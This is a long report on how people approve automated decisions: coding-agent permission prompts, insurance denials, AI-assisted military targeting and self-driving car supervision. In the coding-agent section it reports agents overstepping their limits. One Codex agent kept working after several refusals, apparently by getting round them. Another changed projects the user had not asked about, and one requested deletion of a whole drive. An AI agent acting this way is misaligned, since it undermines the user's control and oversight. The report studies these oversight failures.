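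It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Depending on which is right, between about a quarter and a half of active users had given the agent largely unrestricted use of their command line.

62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. A user who refused nothing in one of those sessions would barely affect the approval rate, because the session would produce almost no prompts.

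OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" allowed all commands beginning with "python". Somebody had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off. Other users switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits on what the agent can do.

OpenAI also published an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions from its internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without approval. The other 720 would each have prompted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 of them and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The agent therefore consulted a person about 3 of the 10,000 actions, though the proportions would differ with another sandbox or another kind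 of work.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports a smaller reduction. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report that agents in its sandbox stop 40% less often than agents outside it, and that about a third of requests on supported systems now run in the sandbox. They also report approval fatigue, especially when someone switches between several agents, but give no measurements.

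All these figures count interruptions, so a company that wants to know whether fewer interruptions make its agents safer or less safe has to look for harm separately.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic tried to measure how explicitly users had asked for the harmful action in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. The model that rated this also graded the sessions for harm, on a scale where deleting rows from a production database scores 7 out of 10.

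Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The first figure is useful on its own because it shows that serious unrequested harm occurs in real sessions where a person is supposed to approve actions. The comparison between the two modes is much less reliable.

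Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each end in serious harm. If the pipeline flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6% and 2.4%. The gap would be similar to Anthropic's even though the two modes were equally dangerous.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised careful human review for high-stakes systems, so if users followed that advice, more of the manual sessions would have involved systems such as production databases, where a mistake can do severe damage.

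Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, but manual sessions keep them in force, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may have run without a prompt. Part of the gap could therefore come from these rules, and users could not have prevented that part even by reading every prompt.

Auto mode's reviewer generally allows a dangerous action only if the user has named the danger, so the grader would probably count that action as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. In a manual session, a user can allow the same action with one click and never mention it in the conversation. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the model graded or how often people agreed with its grades, so it's also hard to judge how precise the percentages are.

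A better test would randomly assign users to the two modes and grade a random sample of sessions from each. Until someone runs that test, the experiment with planted commands is the stronger evidence that auto mode catches more dangers. The flagged sessions are a reason to think the advantage may carry over to real work.

### What developers say they check

Logs can't show whether someone who clicked "allow" had read the request. Two interview studies published in 2026 asked developers directly.

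Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and most had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers asked them what they did before, during and after an agent's work.

A year later, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported interviews with 18 software practitioners about how they understood their agents and how they answered permission requests. Most interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers turned the answers into a survey, which 115 people completed, and 107 of them went on to the questions about permissions. The participants in both studies were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were.

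Even so, only 48% of the survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully. Many looked at only part of a request, with 32% checking which file it named and 25% focusing on the command or the title. About a third (34%) said they skimmed, and 21% approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, since the same person may read one request closely and approve the next without scrutiny.

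Among them, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to save attention, but it won't help with a command like `python3 setup.py`, which looks neither destructive nor surprising.

Sixty-two percent of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it run commands with full administrator rights. An agent asked one interviewee for permission to delete the whole C drive, even though it was supposed to be working in a confined environment. When this interviewee thinks a deletion is justified, they prefer to do it by hand.

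Reviewing finished code was more common than reading prompts carefully, with 74% of all respondents saying they manually reviewed the agent's changes. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study approved "every single line" because coworkers would rely on them to explain how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration.

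Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of them also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

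Twenty-one percent of respondents often approved access to secrets or other sensitive files without looking closely, although reading such a file may leave no trace in the code. Thirty-six percent often did the same for access to the internet and connected services.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who give their agents riskier work may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, so the difference doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

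Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions and discarded most of the others because people had finished suspiciously fast. Their percentages describe a varied group of volunteers and may not hold for developers in general. The comparison between code review and approval is more reliable, because the same people described both.

### When they stop checking

Repetition was one reason people paid less attention to permission requests. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about them over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another pointed out that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

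Deadlines had a similar effect. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said they had generated the code, tested it and shipped it without reading it. Agents also produce more explanation than people want to read, and 42% of respondents sometimes skimmed or skipped the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or overwhelmed by the amount of it.

Repeated success also led 32% of people to watch an agent less closely. This is reasonable if the next task resembles the earlier ones, but an agent that has edited code well for a week hasn't shown that it can be trusted with a production database.

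The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used four shortcuts to review finished work. The first was to treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One participant looked only at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between. This saves a lot of reading, but the reviewer will miss any step where the agent departed from the plan.

They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This check is only as reliable as the tests, as several participants said and as the silent faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment illustrate.

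A third shortcut was to skim the files, summaries or explanations and trust that a serious problem would stand out. Finally, people deferred to the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had known for a month, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

Another participant gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when their answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but two models can easily make the same mistake, particularly if the instructions were unclear.

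Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is too much work for anyone to check in full. A developer who says they "reviewed" an agent's work may therefore have done anything from reading every line to seeing that the tests passed.

### Limits first, then watching and review

Hardly anyone relied on a single method. Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants did much of their work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, worked out a plan with it and split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They reviewed the result afterwards, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unless prompted.

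Working in small pieces partly explains this, because a short task is over before there is much to watch. Participants noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. Stepping in also had limited value. One participant found that new directions rarely got an agent back on course, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. When an agent corrected its finished work, people felt they had to review all of the code again in case it had changed something else.

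Salerno and colleagues' respondents described a more active role:

| How respondents oversee an agent | Share |
| :--- | :--- |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary | 69% |
| Check the result at the end | 52% |
| Set limits beforehand | 50% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40% |
| Review changes step by step | 31% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26% |

The 69% seems to contradict the finding that people rarely watch. Agents were doing longer tasks by 2026, which may have given people more reason to pay attention. The wording of the question also matters, because someone who interrupts one turn in twenty, about the rate in the usage logs, could honestly say that they stop the agent when necessary even if they missed most of the times it was necessary.

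Limits set beforehand work even when nobody is watching. One interviewee's team banned certain folders and commands from the start, and 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Some interviewees also paid less attention when the agent was isolated, relying on the environment to contain any damage, which is safe only for damage it can contain. An interviewee who asked for a change to one project gave the agent access to the whole workspace, and it also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the request did not cover.

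Refusing a request doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within the user's limits either. Another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while it was debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on with the work. The interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether the new approach was within the limits they had tried to set.

It might have been possible to answer that question from a record of the agent's commands. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 58% wanted a lasting log of this kind, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

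## Investigations of mass sign-off in health insurance and military targeting

Unlike developers who tire of permission prompts, people who approve insurance denials or air strikes usually can't turn off the approval step. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and armed forces that use software to draw up target lists say people still make the decisions.

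Insurers and armed forces rarely publish how often reviewers refuse to sign off. Outsiders learn about this mostly from leaked records, former employees, lawsuits and anonymous officials.

### PxDx at Cigna

Cigna is a US health insurer that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. In 2023, the newsrooms ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described its internal records of PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a system much simpler than the AI agents discussed so far. Cigna listed the illnesses for which it would pay for each test or procedure, and the PxDx software checks some of its claims against that list. If the diagnosis doesn't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

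Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Formally, this is per-decision authorisation, because a doctor signs off on each denial.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. If a proper look at a patient's file takes five minutes, they could have properly reviewed no more than about 1,200 of those claims, or one in 250.

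Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It declined to explain further. Cigna also said these reviews happen after treatment, so a denial affects who pays, not whether the patient gets care.

The strongest evidence against Cigna's account comes from Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system. He said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx cases. His statement is more persuasive than the same claim from an anonymous critic because he defends the system, as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna is entitled to refuse, and so had no obvious reason to make it look careless.

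Muney and other former executives also explained that Cigna wanted to deny claims in batches because an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the claims were for about that much, so Cigna had been paying them. In 2014, the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, so an ordinary review of each claim would have used up the savings.

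The duty to review had therefore protected patients even when nobody reviewed anything, because it made small denials unprofitable. Batch signing removed that protection, although denials still carried a signature.

### What appeals can and can't show

The leaked records are good evidence of how many denials the doctors signed and how fast, since Cigna kept them to manage its own staff. They don't show how many denials were wrong, so none of these figures is a catch rate. Some of the rejected tests may have been unnecessary.

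ProPublica followed one case in which Cigna wrongly refused to pay for a $350 blood test. The test had confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

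An appeal is a review after the fact, but the patient has to start it. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without further review. Rogin reported for PBS News that insurers across the industry issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them.

Such low rates make appeals a poor measure of accuracy. A lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, illustrates this. UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company in Minnesota, alleging that it relied on these estimates to stop paying for care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth replied that the program helps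 staff and families plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both numbers are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed, and nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980 denials. The true error rate therefore can't be determined from the appeals alone. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so it could be far below 90%, though it could also be high enough to matter a great deal.

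The evidence about pressure on staff is better. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. An employee with that target can disagree with the program only occasionally.

In February 2025, the judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two go ahead, including one for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether they had. This resembles the European question of whether human involvement was more than token, but here it arises from a contract. The ruling did not find that software had made the decisions. The following month, a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to continue.

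### Rules on who may refuse care

California has tried to ensure that whoever signs a denial has reviewed it. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by using a simple matching list.

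A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can't have done what SB 1120 requires. But the law sets no minimum time per case, and the denial letter would look the same if the doctor had spent ten minutes on the case. To tell the difference, a regulator would need records like Cigna's monthly spreadsheets.

Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own insurance, to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient. The rules also require a doctor or other suitable professional to review a denial before the plan issues it.

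In January 2026, the US Medicare agency also brought AI into traditional Medicare through a programme called WISeR, scheduled to run through 2031. In six states, private companies use AI to screen requests for selected procedures, such as some nerve-stimulator implants and knee operations. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work, so a clinician who overturns a proposed refusal reduces their employer's income.

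Mistakes can also do more harm here than under PxDx. Much of the screening happens before treatment, so Cigna's defence that a denial only affects the bill wouldn't apply. A patient may go without the operation during an appeal.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In military targeting, a wrong approval can kill people within hours, and no appeal can reverse it. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Abraham (2024) described how Israeli officers approved targets in Gaza early in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

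According to Abraham's sources, Lavender is an AI system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Fortune (2024) reports that before the war, the army allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment showed that the target was a senior Hamas operative. Abraham reports that the army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the system had picked someone or look at the intelligence behind the choice.

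One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described normally spending about 20 seconds making sure that each target was male before authorising a bombing.

Checking only the target's sex could catch only one kind of mistake. +972 put Lavender's error rate at 10%, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) notes that a person might, for example, have the same name as a Hamas member or have inherited a phone number. If the system marks 1,000 people, about 100 of them would be marked in error. The officer's check would remove the women among them but approve every man marked because of his name or phone number, even if the officer spent a full minute on it.

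The Israeli military disputes this account. It says Lavender's data is only advisory and people make the key decisions. Responding to the reports, it also described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied using AI to identify militants, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful.

The disagreement is partly about rules and partly about practice. An army can require independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on a target. But the claim that officers had no duty to check the intelligence directly contradicts the military's account.

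The Conversation notes that the account rests on six unnamed intelligence sources, and that a parallel report in the Guardian used the same six. The two reports therefore don't independently corroborate each other. If the six are telling the truth, they can establish that the practice existed and describe things no log would contain, such as what an officer was looking for, but not how common the practice was. The 20 seconds is one person's estimate of their own habit, whereas Cigna's 1.2 seconds is an average from company records covering 300,000 cases.

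### Maven and one target every 86 seconds

The United States used a different kind of system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the war against Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack and with which munitions.

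US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average.

It is easy to read that figure as the time a person had to review each target, but it measures only how fast the strikes came. The average time available for each review is

review time = number of teams × hours available ÷ number of targets

If 50 teams worked in parallel for those 24 hours, each would have had 72 minutes per target. With ten teams, each would have had about 14 minutes. Nobody outside the military knows how many teams there were.

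Reviewers also had more than that day to check the targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of fixed targets, compiled over decades, that military lawyers can scrutinize. Former officials said reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strikes.

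A high rate of strikes requires many reviewers, but Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The investigation was based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. If the one remaining team member had spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, the work would have taken more than twelve 40-hour weeks. The officials also said that the pace of the opening assault had left less time for additional confirmations.

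### The school in Minab

On the first day, Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children.

The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the same compound. Yuan (2026) reports in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese summary of CNN's reporting, that satellite images from 2016 already showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school. Images from December 2025 showed people playing in the schoolyard. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases still listed the site as military.

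The Decoder reports that an intelligence analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. The people who put together the strike never saw the note, although there were more than six years to intervene after it was written.

They did have a more general warning. According to CNN's sources, both of the military's target databases carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were part of the platform on which the military developed its targets. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to the same sources. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly, so analysts first updated the records of targets that could move and threaten US forces, such as missile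 launchers and aircraft. Many entries for fixed sites stayed unchanged, and some were ten years out of date.

Press accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably ordinary human error and unlikely to be new technology. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who compiled the lists. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review had told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. They said some users had expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions, though it wasn't clear why.

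These accounts can be reconciled. People entered the wrong classification years before the war and failed to correct it. Maven then took in the Minab site with other candidates and recommended it for the first day. If reviewers believed that the software had already checked for stale records, they had less reason to check for themselves, which would be automation bias in the form of an error of omission.

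Palantir told Bloomberg, as Torpey reports it, that others are responsible for the data that goes into Maven and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was the cause. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that Maven had not been making this check before, though some of its users expected it to.

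The role of Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven at the time, is even less clear. Officials told The New York Times that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The Decoder, by contrast, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Almost all the information about the causes comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may benefit from a particular explanation. An officer who approved the list looks better if the software misled everyone, while people close to Palantir have reason to stress the bad data. The evidence is stronger for the old classification, which several news organisations reported, and for the changes at the site, which anyone can check in commercial satellite images.

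Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports a UN fact-finding mission's public conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime. The mission found that the United States had failed to confirm that the building was still a military objective, and that this failure went beyond simple negligence. It also said that US forces had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The press accounts of an outdated database entry don't mention this intelligence. Both accounts could be true, but a reviewer who thought a commander was inside would have had another reason to approve the strike.

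The Pentagon's findings could resolve some of this. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that the head of Central Command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". A CNN story carried by KEYT quoted lawmakers as saying that the investigating officer had already submitted a first version in April. Members of Congress demanded the full report in July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

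### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is less specific than requiring a human to approve every strike, which people often assume US policy does.

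Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but senior officials must review and approve most of them before development and again before the military can use them. The military must also test the weapons under realistic conditions, train their operators, and make sure the operators can understand what the weapons are doing. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the area and time its commander intended, it should stop or ask for further instructions.

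None of this would have required anyone to look again at the Minab record. The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, which probably exempts a platform that recommends targets to people. A Tomahawk flying to coordinates that people have chosen doesn't select its own target. The directive also sets no minimum review time and no limit on how old the information about a target can be.

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to verify targets by doing everything feasible to confirm that they are military objectives. The UN mission applied this standard, which is more demanding than requiring human judgement, because a person can exercise judgement over a target and still base that judgement on a ten-year-old record.

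### Pace, information and the cost of refusing

The insurance doctors had no outside reason to hurry, since the patients had already received their treatment and a claim could have waited another day. Cigna set the pace through batch signing and monthly scorecards showing each medical director how many PxDx cases they had cleared. In Iran, commanders set the pace. They had good reason to hurry with some targets, since a mobile missile launcher may be gone in an hour, but the building in Minab was a fixed target, and the United States and Israel had chosen the day the war began.

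Cigna's doctors could have requested the patient's file, and reading it for five minutes might have changed their minds. More time with the Minab record would not have helped a targeting officer, because the record itself contained the wrong classification. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite images with new ones. To catch the error, they needed the analyst's note, a recent image, or a rule that blocked any target with an outdated record until someone updated it. The databases already displayed a warning about outdated records, but commanders could bypass it.

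Approvers in both settings also faced pressure not to refuse. A medical director who opened files would have cleared fewer cases on the scorecard, and each claim that Cigna then paid would have reduced its savings. Analysts who held targets back would have fallen behind while the Pentagon's leaders were asking for more. None of the accounts describes anyone being punished for a refusal, so this pressure may have been mild. But approvers had little pressure to refuse, because a wrong approval harmed a patient with a $350 bill or a child in a classroom, whereas a user who lets an agent delete the wrong folder loses their own files.

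None of the accounts reports how often reviewers rejected a proposed denial or target, which would be the most useful figure for judging these approvals. Cigna's spreadsheets list denials but, according to the former doctors who explained them, don't show how many proposed denials a director turned down. The press reports count the targets that US forces struck, but not those that reviewers took off the list. Regulators could learn more by drawing a random sample of signed denials and having independent doctors read the files. An army could do the same with its approved targets, including those it hasn't yet struck.

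## Incident reports from systems supervised live

Unlike an insurance doctor or a targeting officer, who signs before a decision takes effect, the supervisor of an automated car has to notice a mistake while the car is making it. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct these cases to within a fraction of a second, because test cars record their speed, what their sensors detect and where the person behind the wheel is looking.

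### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental software, which did all the driving on a mapped route. An employee sat behind the wheel with instructions to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

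The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared the car's data with video of the operator. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
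| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and expects her to stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
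| About 1 | Still withholds braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

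Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash completely. It calculated that hard braking could not, so it didn't brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact. When the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from the woman in its path.

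The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no activity.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The operator looked up about one second before the crash, but the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop.

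### The operator's failure and Uber's design

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and failure to guard against automation complacency. Automation complacency is inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically one that rarely fails.

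Either an attentive operator or the Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have prevented the crash or reduced the impact. The operator was watching television, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated how the braking would have responded to 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

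This operator was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and Uber's design had no reliable way to brake without her in an emergency like this one. She should have been watching, but the company had made other people's lives depend on her constant attention.

Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that it was handing back control, and she took over three seconds later. If it had also alerted her 5.6 seconds before the impact and she had responded as quickly, she would have had 2.6 seconds left, just enough to stop. But the software had no basis for predicting a collision at that point, and alerting her to every object it couldn't identify would have caused constant false alarms.

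Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's self-driving test cars carried two employees. One watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to put more test cars on the road. The driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object to the driver using a phone.

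Reviewing recordings after trips could have exposed the problem before anyone was hurt. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. She had completed the route in automated mode 73 times and received a reward for her performance. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes of the final trip, so a supervisor who watched a few minutes of similar driving would probably have noticed.

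When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car again. It added a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause.

The operator had training, authority and a working brake. In the terms Sterz and colleagues use for effective oversight, she lacked the self-control to keep paying attention. She also lacked information, because the car detected the emergency a full second before it alerted her.

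### Drivers who supervise Tesla's software

Many car owners now do a job like the Tempe operator's when they use Tesla's Autopilot or its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), known as FSD.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software gives drivers enough warning. In October 2024, it began examining how FSD performs in poor visibility. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* lists nine reported incidents, one of them fatal. According to Electrek, the regulator was also looking at six other possible cases.

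NHTSA is concerned that FSD doesn't detect when its cameras are impaired or warn the driver appropriately, Transport Topics reports. Tesla didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. Drivers who see fog or glare still can't tell whether the software has lost track of the car in front, so they may have little time left to intervene when they first notice a problem. Carscoops notes that the investigation will examine whether FSD can alert drivers early enough.

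A driver supervising a car at a red light has all the information needed to intervene but very little time. NHTSA opened a second investigation in October 2025, covering 2.88 million Teslas. According to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), carrying a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the regulator had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, cars using FSD entered a junction on red and hit other vehicles. Tesla had not responded, but it updated its software that week.

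Suppose a car approaches a red light at 40 mph. If it brakes comfortably, at 0.3 g, it has to start about 54 metres before the stop line. If the driver brakes hard, at 0.7 g, 23 metres is enough. A driver who expects the car to stop by itself has no reason to worry until it passes the first point, and can't stop before the line once it passes the second. The car covers the 31 metres between them in about 1.7 seconds, so the driver has to react within that time.

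None of these counts gives a failure rate for driver supervision. Calculating one would require the number of times the software made a dangerous mistake, not just the number of cars involved, which is in the millions. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often drivers corrected such mistakes.

Monthly crash figures are also hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in a record 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. The record could reflect more use, worse performance or both. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 950 crashes with deployed airbags in the first nine months of the year. Such crashes rose by 186% from a year earlier in cities and by 160% on motorways, which Motorhead argues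 is faster than the growth in miles.

Tesla responds to such criticism by saying that cars using FSD have far fewer major collisions than human drivers. In a June 2026 letter to the regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind the company's safety claims weak and misleading. Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and the supervising driver together, so a low crash rate could mean that the software rarely makes mistakes or that drivers are good at correcting them.

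It's also hard to learn from individual crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records with important parts blacked out. Without the description of what happened, outsiders can't tell when the danger first appeared or whether the driver tried to respond.

A person who intervenes can make a situation worse, so a crash involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving software isn't always a failure to step in. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden the software in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

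### Robotaxis with safety monitors

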